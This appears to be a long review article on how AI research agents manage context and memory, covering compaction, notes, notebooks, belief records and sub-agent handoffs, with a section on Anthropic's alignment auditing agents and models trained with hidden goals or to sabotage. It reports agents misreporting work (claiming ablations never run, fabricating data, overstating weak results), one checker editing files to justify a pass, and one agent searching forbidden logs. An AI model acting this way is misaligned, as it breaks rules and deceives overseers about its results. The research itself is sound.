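The solve rates have margins of error of three to four points, so the three conditions performed about equally well in the first four rows. Masking was the cheapest in every row but the first. In the last row, masking and summarising both did significantly worse than keeping the full history, and summarising lost more than twice as much as masking.

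Summaries cost more partly because they require extra model calls, which made up as much as 7.2% of the total cost. They also tended to make runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that summaries hide the signs of failure that would otherwise lead an agent to give up. That would fit the constructed example, where the failed alternative was one of the details lost.

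They also combined the methods by masking old outputs first and summarising only after 43 turns. This cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summarising alone. It also raised the solve rate by 2.6 points, but that is only about one problem in the subset of 50.

These results carry over to interpretability only in part. Tool output made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn, and interpretability tools are also verbose, so masking should save a similar amount. But a software agent can usually reopen a file if it loses the old output. The right number of turns to keep also depends on the harness. When Lindenbauer and colleagues tried a second harness, OpenHands, masking after ten turns did much worse, and they had to keep 58 turns to match the summaries. The models they tested are also from 2025, and newer ones may write better summaries.

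Clearing also helped in Anthropic's own tests. *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, the company's product announcement from September 2025, reports that clearing improved performance by 29% on an internal test of search agents, and by 39% when combined with a tool for saving notes to files. In a separate test with 100 turns of web search, clearing reduced token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks that would otherwise have failed because they ran out of context. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and the announcement gives neither the underlying scores nor the number of tasks. Part of the benefit may come simply from runs no longer hitting the context limit.

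Summaries can also help an agent. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) studied data-analysis agents and found that compaction raised GPT-5.4's score on one test by 6.4 points. With compaction, some agents that tended to answer too early also became more likely to submit a correct value that had appeared in a tool output, which fits the earlier evidence that agents overlook findings in a long history. But runs with compaction made 1.7 to 3.1 times as many calls as runs without it, and among agents that usually stopped early, the share of long, repetitive runs rose from 11% to 23%.

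### What happens after several summaries?

A long investigation goes through compaction more than once. Each new summary covers the previous summary and whatever has happened since, so a detail from the first stretch of work has to survive every pass. If it survives each pass with probability p, independently of the others, it survives k passes with probability

P = p^k

With p = 0.9, that gives 59% after five passes and 35% after ten.

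The number of passes depends on the size of the context window. Under the earlier assumptions, a full account of the 64-head circuit produces 8.1 million tokens. If compaction starts at 90% of the window and leaves about 13,000 tokens of instructions and summary, the harness compacts about nine times with a million-token window and about 48 times with a 200,000-token window. A detail from the first stretch would then have a 39% chance of surviving with the larger window and less than a 1% chance with the smaller one. To keep 90% of the early details through nine passes, p would have to be almost 0.99.

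Independence is an unrealistic assumption, though, because some details are much more likely to survive than others. Suppose that half of the details are headline findings that always survive, and the other half survive each pass with probability 0.8. The average after one pass is still 90%. After ten passes it is 55% rather than 35%, but that includes all of the headline findings and only 11% of the finer details. An agent could then keep most of its conclusions but little of the evidence for them.

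Details also tend to disappear together. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) put a coding agent through repeated compaction and checked each summary for ten facts. Of 108 summaries, 106 contained none of the facts and two contained all ten. Those two came after the agent had accidentally brought the facts back into its context with a file search, and the facts were gone again one pass later. Here a fact's chance of survival depended on whether it had recently been in the context, which a constant p can't represent.

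In another experiment, *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) had an agent read a long document with twelve facts spread through it. The agent read in chunks and compacted its memory at intervals. With summaries alone, it recalled 33% to 56% of the facts at the end, and it did worst when it compacted most often. When it could retrieve the original text, it recalled about 95% however often it compacted.

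### Do agents look up the originals?

Originals stored on disk don't lose detail with each round of summarisation, because no model rewrites them. However, a stored detail is useful only if the agent realises it needs it and looks for it.

Li and colleagues tested ACM with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 150 difficult search questions from the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark. They also trained the model to manage its context better, using 680 other questions from the same benchmark. The training used no questions from DeepSearchQA, a second search test.

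| Method | BrowseComp-Plus | DeepSearchQA | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, up to 128,000 tokens | 57.0% | 36.7% | 48.9% |
| Summaries only (two methods) | 60.8% and 61.4% | 37.1% and 38.0% | 47.5% and 48.0% |
| ACM, untrained | 63.5% | 40.5% | 50.8% |
| ACM, trained | 72.7% | 42.5% | 53.0% |

Without training, ACM beat the better summary method on BrowseComp-Plus by about three questions. It beat both summary methods on all three tests, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the originals, because an ACM agent also decides for itself when to compress, and that alone could explain the difference. The trained agent made more tool calls than the agent with the full history (46.2 per BrowseComp-Plus question, compared with 19.5), although its context peaked lower (54,000 tokens, compared with 63,000).

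In one successful run, the trained agent worked through 222,000 tokens of history with a 128,000-token context window, going back to the stored messages several times. The untrained model had failed the same question in all four attempts. GPT-5.5, a far stronger model, almost never used either of the ACM tools. Li and colleagues think this suggests that even strong models need training to manage their own context, but they also note that many of the tasks were easy enough for GPT-5.5 to solve without managing its context.

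Devoto and colleagues measured how often agents reopened archived material after compacting their context. The agents answered questions about US government finances, which required reading long documents, and took part in machine-learning competitions. GPT-6.1 Sol reopened archived material after 18.6% of its compactions, Kimi K3 after 6.9% and DeepSeek V4 Pro after 3.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 did so after 14.1%, but it compacted its context in only 4% of tasks, so this estimate is unreliable.

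A low lookup rate isn't necessarily a failure, since a good summary makes most lookups unnecessary. GPT-6.1 Sol cut its context more drastically than the other models, so it had more reason to look back. It also gained the most from managing its own context. With a budget of 32,000 tokens, it answered 56% of the finance questions, compared with 21% when the harness decided when to summarise. The gains shrank as the budget grew, so an agent with a million-token window might see little benefit until its investigation is many times longer than the window.

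Agents can be persistent when they know what is missing. In the *Delivery, Not Storage* experiment, the agent had markers to search for, and it ended one run by searching the harness's session logs for the lost facts and copying out what it found, although every prompt had forbidden this. The agent in the constructed example would have no markers for the copying hypothesis, because its summary never mentions that test. With even a short line in the summary, such as "copying ruled out, see event 212", the agent would know that the test existed and where to find the numbers.

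## What should an agent write down outside its context window?

A pointer such as "copying ruled out, see event 212" is useful only if it survives the next compaction. An agent can ensure this by writing the line to a file as soon as it has run the test, much as the SPAR agent saved its insights. Files and other stores outside the context window are the agent's external memory. Compaction doesn't alter them, and the agent can open them in a new session.

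The common forms of external memory differ in how the agent writes them, finds them again and corrects them:

| Form | Writing | Finding it again | Correcting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free notes | Whenever something seems worth keeping | File name, keyword search or an index | Edit or delete the old text |
| Session log | One new entry per session | By date, or by reading it through | Add an entry and leave the old one |
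| Configuration file | Set a value, such as a sample size or random seed | The code loads it on every run | Overwrite the value |
| Notebook | Run code, which stores its output below it | Timestamp and label | Edit the cell and rerun it |
| Statement of current beliefs | Revise it after each result | Always in the window | Replace the belief that no longer holds |

Correcting old entries is often the weak point of an agent's memory system. Many systems do little or no upkeep, so outdated entries pile up beside newer ones. Of the ten memory systems for general-purpose agents that Omri and colleagues surveyed, five only add records, two merge new facts into old ones, and three let the model rewrite what it has stored.

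Free-form notes are easy to write but hard to search once there are many. In *FS-Researcher*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a web-research agent a folder of notes with an index file. Every statement in the notes had to cite a saved copy of the web page it came from. After each session the agent checked the notes against a fixed checklist and reopened any task that fell short. On 100 hard search questions, GPT-5 answered 68.0% correctly with this setup and 54.9% in its official harness. The two harnesses differ in more than their notes, so the notes may explain only part of the gain. An interpretability agent could likewise cite the raw experiment output behind each statement in its notes.

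### Four research projects in shared files

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), from the AI research lab Lossfunk, describes in detail four attempts to have agents take a machine-learning idea to a finished paper with little human help. The agents relied on shared files. None of the four attempts was an interpretability project.

Six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro generated ideas, wrote hypotheses, planned experiments, evaluated the results, decided on revisions and outlined the paper. Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments and drafted the text. Each idea had its own repository, which all the agents shared. At the start of a task, an agent received a list of the files and chose which to read.

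Three of the projects failed:

- **Coordination with unfamiliar partners in a card game.** The coding agent squeezed the experiment into one file and delivered a simplified skeleton. It also kept returning to an unmaintained software library after instructions to use a different one.
- **Planning in unpredictable environments.** The training loop completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour, so the agent replaced the search method at the heart of the idea with a standard technique. The new method and the baseline then both got near-perfect scores, and the experiment couldn't tell them apart.
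- **A new training objective for world models**, which predict how an environment will change. The agent rebuilt an existing system as a baseline but fed it zeros instead of real rewards. The baseline performed 95% below established benchmarks, which made any comparison meaningless.

The fourth project tried to detect jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training) by measuring how much a model's answers vary in meaning. The method missed 85% to 98% of them. The revision agent then turned the project into a study of why the method fails. The paper was accepted at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 submissions.

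As sessions and files accumulated, the agents lost track of earlier decisions, settings and finished work. The coding agent made up its own hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) instead of taking them from the plan, and the people running the project could no longer tell which conditions an experiment had used. The agent also called functions it had written earlier with the wrong arguments. When it drafted the paper, it relied on recent files and didn't reopen the original idea, so the draft read like a list of experiments with no motivation.

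Better notes probably would not have saved the three failed projects. Trehan and Chopra blame those failures mostly on agents that replaced a difficult method with an easier one, fell back on habits from their training data, or designed poor experiments. They list memory among the main problems of only the fourth project, which succeeded, and an agent has less history to forget when a project fails early.

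### A config file, session logs and too many files

Trehan and Chopra added a configuration file for the hyperparameters, included it in every task prompt, and gave the agent a standing instruction to consult it. The agent no longer had to choose whether to look up the settings. This did not fully solve the problem, because the agent sometimes ignored standing instructions.

Claude Code also wrote a log at the end of each session. Each entry listed the completed work, the technical decisions and the reasons for them, and the exact names of new or changed files. The prompt prohibited deleting, overwriting or summarising earlier entries, so old decisions would keep their original wording. It also prohibited plans for next steps, which the standard compaction prompts explicitly require. It did not require results or failed attempts, but an interpretability agent would need to record both.

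Trehan and Chopra found the logs helpful, but the agents had a growing number of files to manage. If nobody may shorten a log, it eventually becomes too long for the agent to read in full, like the history it was meant to replace, and the agent has to guess which entries matter.

The study can't show how much either remedy helped, because Trehan and Chopra tried only four ideas and ran no ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a system and measure the effect. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, ran such a test on AiScientist, a group of agents that do machine-learning engineering. The agents only add to their experiment logs, keep old versions of their plans and analyses, and can overwrite short-lived control information. Each agent starts from a short map of the files and their purposes, which is one way to deal with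 having too many files.

Without the shared files, AiScientist's score on PaperBench, which tests agents on replicating research papers, fell by 6.4 points from the low thirties. On a set of machine-learning competitions, it won medals in 50% instead of 82%. The agents could still get a first version running, and most of the loss came in later rounds of improvement. That fits the idea that files matter more as a project gets longer. But the files also carried work between agents, and the ablation removed them all at once, so it can't show which kind of file was most useful.

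### Evaluators that trusted the report

In Lossfunk's projects, failed experiments passed as successes. Trehan and Chopra traced this to evaluating agents that relied on the coding agent's report of each experiment instead of the raw logs. Even when the results were plainly broken, the evaluators picked out the positive numbers and ignored the fundamental problems. In the jailbreak project, the evaluator missed degenerate output until a person stepped in.

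The evaluator did catch some problems, including that the planning project had dropped its central method and that the world-model baseline was broken. Trehan and Chopra don't report how often it was misled, but they recommend that an evaluator work from raw logs and original data, or at least have strict instructions to prioritize them over any report.

The same risk applies to an agent that reads its own old notes. A session that reads "ablation confirms the circuit" is in the evaluator's position, because it didn't see the experiment and the model that wrote the sentence tends towards optimism. Goodfire observed this tendency in interpretability work. One agent generated synthetic data when a bug stopped it from producing real results. Agents also described an F1 score of 0.5 (on a scale where 1 is perfect) as "meaningful signal", or emphasised the one input in a hundred that showed the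 desired effect. If the notes contain only these descriptions, the next session has no reason to doubt them.

### A notebook keeps the result with its code

Goodfire's research agent, Scribe, works in a notebook that holds code, results and commentary in a single file. Each notebook covers one experiment and has a timestamp and a descriptive label in its name.

Goodfire adopted this design partly because agents that write scripts tend to create new ones instead of editing the old. Projects filled up with loose image files and scripts such as `run_analysis_new.py` and `run_analysis_fixed_parallel.py`, and an agent in a later session would struggle to tell which script had produced which figure. In a notebook, each figure is directly below the code that drew it. But the notebook's variables and loaded models disappear when the program stops.

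In one test, Scribe received a genomics model, the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, an SAE trained on the model, and the open-ended task of finding interesting features. It found a feature that human researchers had already reported, which is active on ribosomal RNA genes, and presented it in a figure. The notebook lets a reader check which data and feature the figure came from, even if the agent's commentary is wrong.

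A notebook can still mislead if the agent edits a cell without rerunning it, because the old result remains under the new code. Even a folder of well-labelled notebooks doesn't show an agent starting a new session which conclusions still hold. Goodfire also tried keeping standing knowledge in an `AGENTS.md` file, which an agent reads at the start of every session, but concluded that even the best such file can't support the continual learning a research project needs.

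### Checking a record against its code

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, measured how much a reader can miss in a written account of research. They built MechEvalAgent, which reviews interpretability research by running the code behind it, and tested it on 30 projects. Human researchers wrote ten of them, and a research agent built on Scribe produced ten replications of known results and ten open-ended studies.

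Each project had to include a plan, a report, the code and a walkthrough of it. MechEvalAgent compared the conclusions with the recorded results and the plan with the implementation. It then tried to reproduce the results in a fresh session with access to the plan and the code but not the report, so that it could not copy the conclusions.

In one replication, of the "Mary and John" circuit in GPT-2, the agent's report stated that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis, although the circuit it had found retained −4.2% of the full model's performance. In an open-ended study, removing the supposedly important circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. Another report gave a correlation of 0.66 but left out that the code had used only the first 20 examples. On the full dataset, the correlation was 0.72. The error made the result look worse, but nobody could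 have found it from the report.

In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about the same project, Tan (2025) describes agents that claimed to have run ablation studies when the code contained none. Others claimed to have run a causal test but had used a check that was not causal. One "validation" only confirmed that a component was on the agent's own list. A later session that found "validated by ablation" in a note would probably skip the ablation, even though it was still needed.

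MechEvalAgent agreed with human reviewers on more than 80% of its checks. It found 67 of the 87 problems that the humans had identified, and 51 more that they had missed. Agreement dropped to about 45% for versions that could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it. These versions failed projects too often, whereas Lossfunk's evaluators were too lenient, and both lacked the evidence to judge properly. A reviewer also criticised one project for switching to a different target model without explanation, but the code showed that the agent switched only after the first model had failed to load.

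These figures are limited because the human reviewers were three of the study's authors, and each project had only one human reviewer. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, even though its prompt forbade this. A record should therefore be read-only for the agent that checks it.

### Keeping a statement of current beliefs

Logs and notebooks preserve what happened, but an agent also needs to know where the investigation stands now. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, published in October, replace the growing history with an explicit statement of the agent's beliefs. Their system, PoS, maintains the state

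B = (W, G, Δᴱ, Δᴬ)

where W describes the world as the agent currently understands it, G is the goal, Δᴱ lists what the agent still needs to learn, and Δᴬ lists what it still needs to do. Every belief in W has a confidence level and a source, with supporting evidence where available. An interpretability agent might store the belief that head 14.5 helps recall a landmark's country, and list under Δᴱ that nobody has tested landmarks outside Europe.

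After each action, the agent drafts an update. Another model call checks whether the draft contradicts itself or the observed evidence, and the agent revises it before saving. PoS also watches for an agent that keeps working without getting anywhere. In diagnosis tasks, it measures progress as

d = ½ Σ |c_new(x) − c_old(x)|

where c(x) is the agent's confidence in belief x and the sum runs over all its inferred beliefs. If d stays close to zero for several steps while the same questions remain open, PoS tells the agent to look for evidence that would separate its hypotheses. The SPAR agent that rephrased one explanation 45 times without a new experiment might well have triggered this rule.

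Luo and colleagues compared PoS with five other methods, including keeping the full history. ALFWorld tests household tasks in a simulated home, and LOCA-Bench tests work with long descriptions of an environment. RCA-100 asks for the cause of software failures, and ClinDiag for medical diagnoses. Each cell below shows the success rate of the best other method, followed by that of PoS:

| Benchmark | Qwen3.7-Plus | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
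|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 72.4% → 88.8% | 91.8% → 94.0% | 95.5% → 97.0% |
| LOCA-Bench | 52.6% → 56.4% | 70.9% → 74.3% | 65.9% → 70.9% |
| RCA-100 | 28.2% → 38.8% | 41.8% → 51.5% | 40.8% → 49.5% |
| ClinDiag | 41.9% → 45.0% | 51.8% → 54.8% | 46.9% → 52.2% |

PoS came first in all 12 comparisons. None of the benchmarks involves studying a neural network, but the diagnosis tests are the most relevant to interpretability because the agent has to gather evidence and choose between competing explanations. The gains on RCA-100 are large in relative terms, but the test has only 103 cases, so the improvement with Qwen3.7-Plus is 11 more correct answers.

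Maintaining the beliefs also takes many tokens. On RCA-100, PoS used 1.8 million tokens per case with Qwen3.7-Plus, about five times as many as an agent that kept the full history. The comparison doesn't show how well the other methods would have done with the same token budget. Without the consistency check, PoS used 36% fewer tokens, but its accuracy dropped from 38.8% to 31.1%. On ClinDiag, removing the check lowered the score by less than one point with any of the three models, so the check's value depends on the task.

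During an investigation, an agent could update its beliefs less often, for example once per hypothesis instead of after every tool call. But a belief is only a summary, so the agent also needs to record where to find the experiment behind it in a later session.

### An example record

The following record combines a belief with links to its evidence. The feature and all the numbers are invented.

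| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Feature 71204 is active where a writer corrects an earlier statement ("no, wait, it was Tuesday"). Tested in English only. |
| Evidence | Mean activation of 18.6 on 40 corrections and 1.2 on 40 matched sentences without one. Data: `results/corrections/run2.json`. Code: notebook `1103_corrections`, cell 14. |
| Counter-evidence | Mean activation of 7.9 on 12 sentences such as "I actually love it", which correct nothing. Data: `results/actually/run1.json`. |
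| Rejected alternative | The feature only detects the word "actually". On 15 corrections without that word, the mean was still 17.1. Data: `results/no_actually/run1.json`. |
| Abandoned test | Steering at strength 8 produced gibberish. Lower strengths not tried. Output: `results/steering/run1.txt`. |
| Confidence | Moderate, because the counter-evidence is unexplained. |
| Next test | 40 new sentences with "actually" used for emphasis. Drop the claim if the mean exceeds 9.3, half the value for corrections. |
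| Measured | 3 November 2026, with version 2 of the SAE. |

The counter-evidence lets an agent starting a new session see where the claim is weakest. The abandoned test has its own field because the steering run gave no evidence for or against the claim, and a later agent could mistake "steering didn't work" for a negative result. The agent set the threshold for the next test before seeing the data, which makes it harder to describe a bad result as a success.

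Suppose the agent runs the test in the next session and gets a mean of 11.4. It changes the status of the claim to "rejected", adds the new result and leaves the old numbers in place, so that it doesn't propose the same explanation again in a later session.

At roughly 400 tokens each, records for all 64 heads of the large circuit from earlier would total about 26,000 tokens, compared with 8.1 million for the full history. The agent could read them all at once, or start from an index with one line per claim. But the file paths help only if they point to the right evidence. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, only 60% of the citations in GPT-5's reports supported the statement they accompanied, partly because GPT-5 tended to put several citations at the end of a paragraph. It is therefore safer to give every number its own path.

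### How old notes mislead a later session

A record can also become outdated, for example when the agent finds a bug in the code that measures activations. *When Memory Lies* (2026) tested agents on navigation. A GPT-4o agent that trusted outdated notes about its surroundings succeeded in 14.4% of runs, compared with 28.8% when it had no notes. Checking each entry before use made the notes safer for all four models in the study. A wrong note about an SAE feature won't end a run as abruptly, but it can lead the agent to pursue the wrong hypothesis for hours.

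An agent might follow an old note even when the correct value is in its context. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave four small Qwen3 models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) a current fact from a reliable source, such as the room for a meeting, and a stored note that contradicted it. When the note was plainly old, the smallest model followed it 19% of the time and the others almost never did. In the most misleading version, the note appeared to be newer than the current fact, and the smallest model followed it 63% of the time and the largest every time.

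The larger models were better at reading the dates, and this was associated with relying more on the false note. Dating the false note just one day later than the current fact was enough to mislead them. Any agent that rewrites its notes can give an old measurement a new date in the same way, for example by copying a result from October into a summary in November. The example record avoids this by giving the date of the measurement instead of the date of writing.

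Adding each note's source improved accuracy for all four of Hu and Ramachandran's models. Settling conflicts between notes before the model saw them worked better, bringing all four models close to perfect accuracy. A research agent could do the same by updating its list of current claims as soon as a new result comes in and keeping the old version in the log. The percentages probably don't carry over to research agents, because the models tested were far smaller than those agents use and the tasks were simple choices between three options.

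Agents also fail to act on correct notes. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), tool-using agents had the correct, most recent value among their retrieved notes in 55 hard test cases but acted on it in only 30. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) uses a separate memory agent to bring a note back into the context when it is likely to affect the next decision, which improved results on command-line and customer-service tasks. For an interpretability investigation, the note about "actually" would have to appear when the agent writes new test sentences, as well as at the start of the session.

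Correcting one record may not be enough, because others can depend on it. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 scenarios for personal assistants, found that models could recognise an outdated memory but still fail to act on the update. They had particular trouble when one change made several other memories invalid. If feature 71204 turns out to respond to emphasis as well as corrections, the agent needs to recheck every later record that used the feature to detect corrections. It can find those records easily only if each one lists the claims it relies on.

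## What is lost when agents hand findings to one another?

Notes in external memory help an agent pick up its own work in a later session. An agent can also give part of the work to a sub-agent, which has seen none of the history. To explain the 64-head circuit from earlier, a lead agent could start one sub-agent per head. The lead agent would read 64 short reports and never see most of the 8.1 million tokens behind them.

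Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Subagents vs Agent Skills*, define this kind of handoff for general-purpose agents. In slightly simplified notation, a sub-agent starts with instructions m and an input x from the lead agent:

c_0 = m ⊕ x

Here c_0 is the sub-agent's starting context and ⊕ means appending text. The context grows with every tool call, but the lead agent receives only the sub-agent's final message.

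The lead agent can leave necessary information out of its instructions, such as a rule to compare every head with random heads. A sub-agent can omit details from its report, and the lead agent can lose more when it merges several reports into one conclusion. A report resembles a compaction summary but is harder to write well, because the sub-agent writes it without seeing the other sub-agents' findings and so can't predict which details will matter when the lead agent compares them.

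### Anthropic's investigator agent

In July 2025, Anthropic described an agent that audits other language models for hidden problems. It can chat with the target model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Anthropic tested the agent on a model the company had trained to have a hidden goal. Four teams of human researchers had already investigated that model.

*When AI Snitches*, a summary of the research by the software vendor Maxim AI, describes how the target model got its goal. The model's training data included fake research papers about 52 invented biases of reward models (models that score answers during training), such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Anthropic then trained the target to exploit 47 of the biases, and it went on to exploit the other five. It had learned to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly. Of the four human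 teams, the three that could inspect the model's weights and training data found the goal. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it.

The agent wins if it discovers that the target model has learned about these biases. It won in 13% of single runs under what Anthropic calls realistic conditions. Anthropic then ran many copies in parallel and had an outer agent combine their findings, which raised the rate to 42%.

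Anthropic says single runs had a low success rate partly because the agent held on to its first hypotheses. It also says its agents sometimes struggled in ways a human would not, for example "with maintaining state over the course of a long investigation". This comes directly from people who built such an agent, but it is only an example in a list of limitations, and Anthropic doesn't report how many runs went wrong in this way.

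*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Boyer, 2025), a set of reading-group notes on Anthropic's full post, lists memory management as one of several weaknesses in the agent, along with task tracking. According to the notes, the agent also did not page through long tool results and was hard to prompt into using its tools. It was far less successful when its interpretability tools drew on all three of the target's training datasets, so irrelevant material in the tool output may have hurt it as much as poor memory did.

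### A run of 781 turns

Anthropic published the transcript of one run that lasted 781 turns, counting the agent's comments and its tool calls separately. The agent had chat, raw text completion, two ways of searching the training data, and a memory directory, but no interpretability tools.

The agent first looked for notes from an earlier session. It found none, so it created a log with headings for hypotheses, findings, behaviours and next steps. At turn 30 it blamed the target's odd behaviour on a commercial bias. At turn 126 it found a fictional study of reward-model biases in the training data, and by turn 132 it had concluded that the target had learned from such fictional research.

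This was close to the truth, but the agent continued for almost 650 more turns. At turn 738 it noticed the same odd behaviours in conversations about beekeeping, sewing and coin collecting, and reasoned that research on reward models could not have caused them. In its final report, it attributed the problem with 95% confidence to coordinated fabrication "across virtually all areas of human knowledge". A simpler explanation is that a model that has learned to please reward models does so on any topic.

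The final report mentions the fictional research, but only as one of four supposed sources. It also lists 139 behaviours, although the training documents described 52 biases. Some entries, such as giving several examples where one would do, are general enough that they could apply to many chatbots. Others are conclusions about the investigation. An outer agent that received only this report would have to recognise that the narrow finding from turn 132 was the most useful one in it, and that the broad claim that replaced it was probably wrong. The SPAR agent tended to refine a correct explanation into a worse one, which would cause the same problem in a handoff.

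### What did pooling the runs add?

By Boyer's account, each run took three to eight hours, and the outer agent started with ten randomly chosen reports. If 13% of all reports are correct, the chance that at least one of the ten is correct is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.13)^10 ≈ 75%

The outer agent won 42% of the time, so in at least a third of its attempts it probably had a correct report in its context and still reached the wrong answer. Maxim AI gives the single-run rate as 10% to 13%. At 10%, the chance that the outer agent had a correct report falls to 65%, and it failed despite having one in at least 23% of attempts. The estimate assumes that the pooled runs were as good as the single ones and that every winning run stated its finding in its report. If some winning runs left it out, those findings were lost when the reports were written, before the outer agent merged them.

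Pooling was still a large improvement, since picking one of the ten reports at random would have won only 13% of the time. Any of several things could explain the gain. Ten runs search more of the target model's behaviour than one does. Each run also starts without a hypothesis, so the outer agent sees competing explanations and is less likely to fixate on one. The outer agent reads ten reports instead of ten long histories, so it has less to keep in memory. The gain could also come from the extra computing time, since ten runs take 30 to 80 hours before the outer agent starts.

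Further tests could separate these explanations. Giving a single agent as much time as ten runs would show how much of the gain comes from effort. A short program could pick the most common root cause in the ten reports, which would show what coverage achieves without an outer agent. Giving the outer agent the ten full histories instead of the reports would test the role of memory. Without such comparisons, the jump from 13% to 42% is weak evidence that handoffs solve the memory problem.

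The figures may also be too high for audits of other models. Anthropic developed the agent on the same game it used for the test and acknowledges that this could make the results unrepresentative.

Pooling also does little to correct an error that every run makes. In *How good a detective is an AI?*, an informal test on one detective game, the same agent played the case nine times and fell for the same decoy every time. An outer agent that read those nine reports would see unanimous support for the wrong suspect.

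Someone still has to judge the agents' findings. In a later Anthropic test, published in January 2026, an automated auditing agent working alone found only one of three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage its work. With a human auditor involved, the audit identified all three. The human may have read the agent's findings more critically, asked better questions, or both.

### Helpers that return everything

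Delegation works differently when a helper returns raw results instead of a conclusion. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AuditBench* while comparing 13 sets of tools for an auditing agent. They built 56 target models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. The agent could submit up to ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

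With ordinary chat tools, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time. With the two best tool sets, it succeeded in more than half of its runs. In both sets, a helper model wrote varied prompts for the target, and the tool returned every prompt with the target's answer. The agent could give the helper a hint about what to look for, but the helper did not interpret the answers.

Seeing the full set of answers helped the agent find one hidden behaviour. The target gave only enthusiastic feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The tool returned conversations with many kinds of users, including some who introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers, and the agent spotted the difference. If a helper had returned only a summary, such as "the model is sometimes overly positive", the agent could have missed the pattern.

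The gain may come as much from the number of prompts as from the handoff. Agents that had to operate the sampling tools themselves often called them only five to ten times before returning to ordinary conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues think this is part of why the helper was useful.

The agent could also hand a whole investigation to Petri, a separate auditing system, and read its results. This worked less well than the two best tools, but most of Petri's standard instructions are meant for finding sabotage, which is a poor match for the 14 behaviours. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether it is better to delegate a whole investigation or only the writing of prompts.

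An agent may not use results even when they are complete. Sheshadri and colleagues also asked a language model, with no agent involved, whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour. Tools that passed this check often did not improve the agent's success rate. Some agents rarely used the tool, some followed false leads in noisy output, and others saw the right behaviour but took it for an incidental quirk. Anthropic's outer agent may have had the same difficulty using correct reports.

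### Two weak effects with the same flaw

This example and its numbers are invented. A lead agent is investigating whether head 2 in layer 17 of a target model helps the model recall which country a landmark is in. It writes 60 pairs of prompts, saves them as `landmarks_v1.json` and starts two sub-agents, which both use that file. Sub-agent A uses activation patching, and sub-agent B replaces the head's output with its average over unrelated text.

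In 12 of the 60 pairs, the landmark's name contains the country, as in "the Great Wall of China". The target model can answer those prompts by copying a word, without recalling anything. Head 17.2 does this copying and has no other role in the task.

| Detail | In the two runs | In the two reports | In the merged report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Patching (A), averaging (B) | Patching (A), averaging (B) | "Two independent methods" |
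| Prompts | `landmarks_v1.json` in both | "60 pairs about landmarks" | Missing |
| Mean fall in the probability of the right country | 0.04 (A), 0.05 (B) | 0.04 (A), 0.05 (B) | "Weak but consistent" |
| Fall on the 12 pairs that name the country | 0.20 (A), 0.25 (B) | Missing | Missing |
| Fall on the other 48 pairs | 0.00 in both | Missing | Missing |

The lead agent concludes that head 17.2 probably helps recall the country. Both reports are accurate, but each alone would justify only a cautious claim. The lead agent draws a more confident conclusion from the two together because it treats their results as separate pieces of evidence.

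Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Let O be the odds that the head recalls countries, and let L_A and L_B be how many times more likely each result is if it does than if it doesn't. For independent results,

O_after = O_before × L_A × L_B

Suppose the lead agent starts with even odds and judges each result three times as likely if the hypothesis is true. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios gives odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. But B's result was almost certain once A had found an effect, because the same 12 pairs produced both. B's likelihood ratio, L_B, should therefore be close to 1, which leaves odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. An agent that looked at the results pair by pair would find no support for the hypothesis.

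Information was lost at every stage of this handoff. The lead agent did not tell the sub-agents how it had written the prompts or ask them to check the file. The sub-agents left out the file name and the results for individual pairs. By the time of the merge, the lead agent had no sign that anything was wrong. Starting eight more sub-agents with the same file would only have made the lead agent more confident.

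### Passing on the whole history

A lead agent can avoid some of these losses if it can open the sub-agents' full histories. *Harness as a Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for this called JAZ. An agent in JAZ works by writing Python code, and its own history is a variable in that code. To hand over its work, it passes the variable to a sub-agent along with a summary and next steps, so no model has to copy or rewrite the history. The sub-agent can search the history with code without having all of it in its context window.

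Li and colleagues tested JAZ on StuLife, which simulates a student's semester as 1,284 tasks in a fixed order. A typical run takes 3,000 to 5,000 model calls, far more than one context window can hold. When an agent's window filled up, the harness told it to hand all the remaining work to a new sub-agent. Of the 939 graded tasks, 207 required information from more than 50 tasks earlier, which Li and colleagues call far recall. All the agents ran on GPT-5.4 nano, and the figures are averages over three runs:

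| Method | All graded tasks passed | Far-recall tasks passed | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory between tasks | 52.5% | 24.8% | $4.40 |
| Sub-agents without the history variable | 60.0% | 32.0% | $13.10 |
| Letta, a harness with a built-in memory system | 70.9% | 61.8% | $42.10 |
| JAZ | 72.6% | 69.9% | $18.30 |

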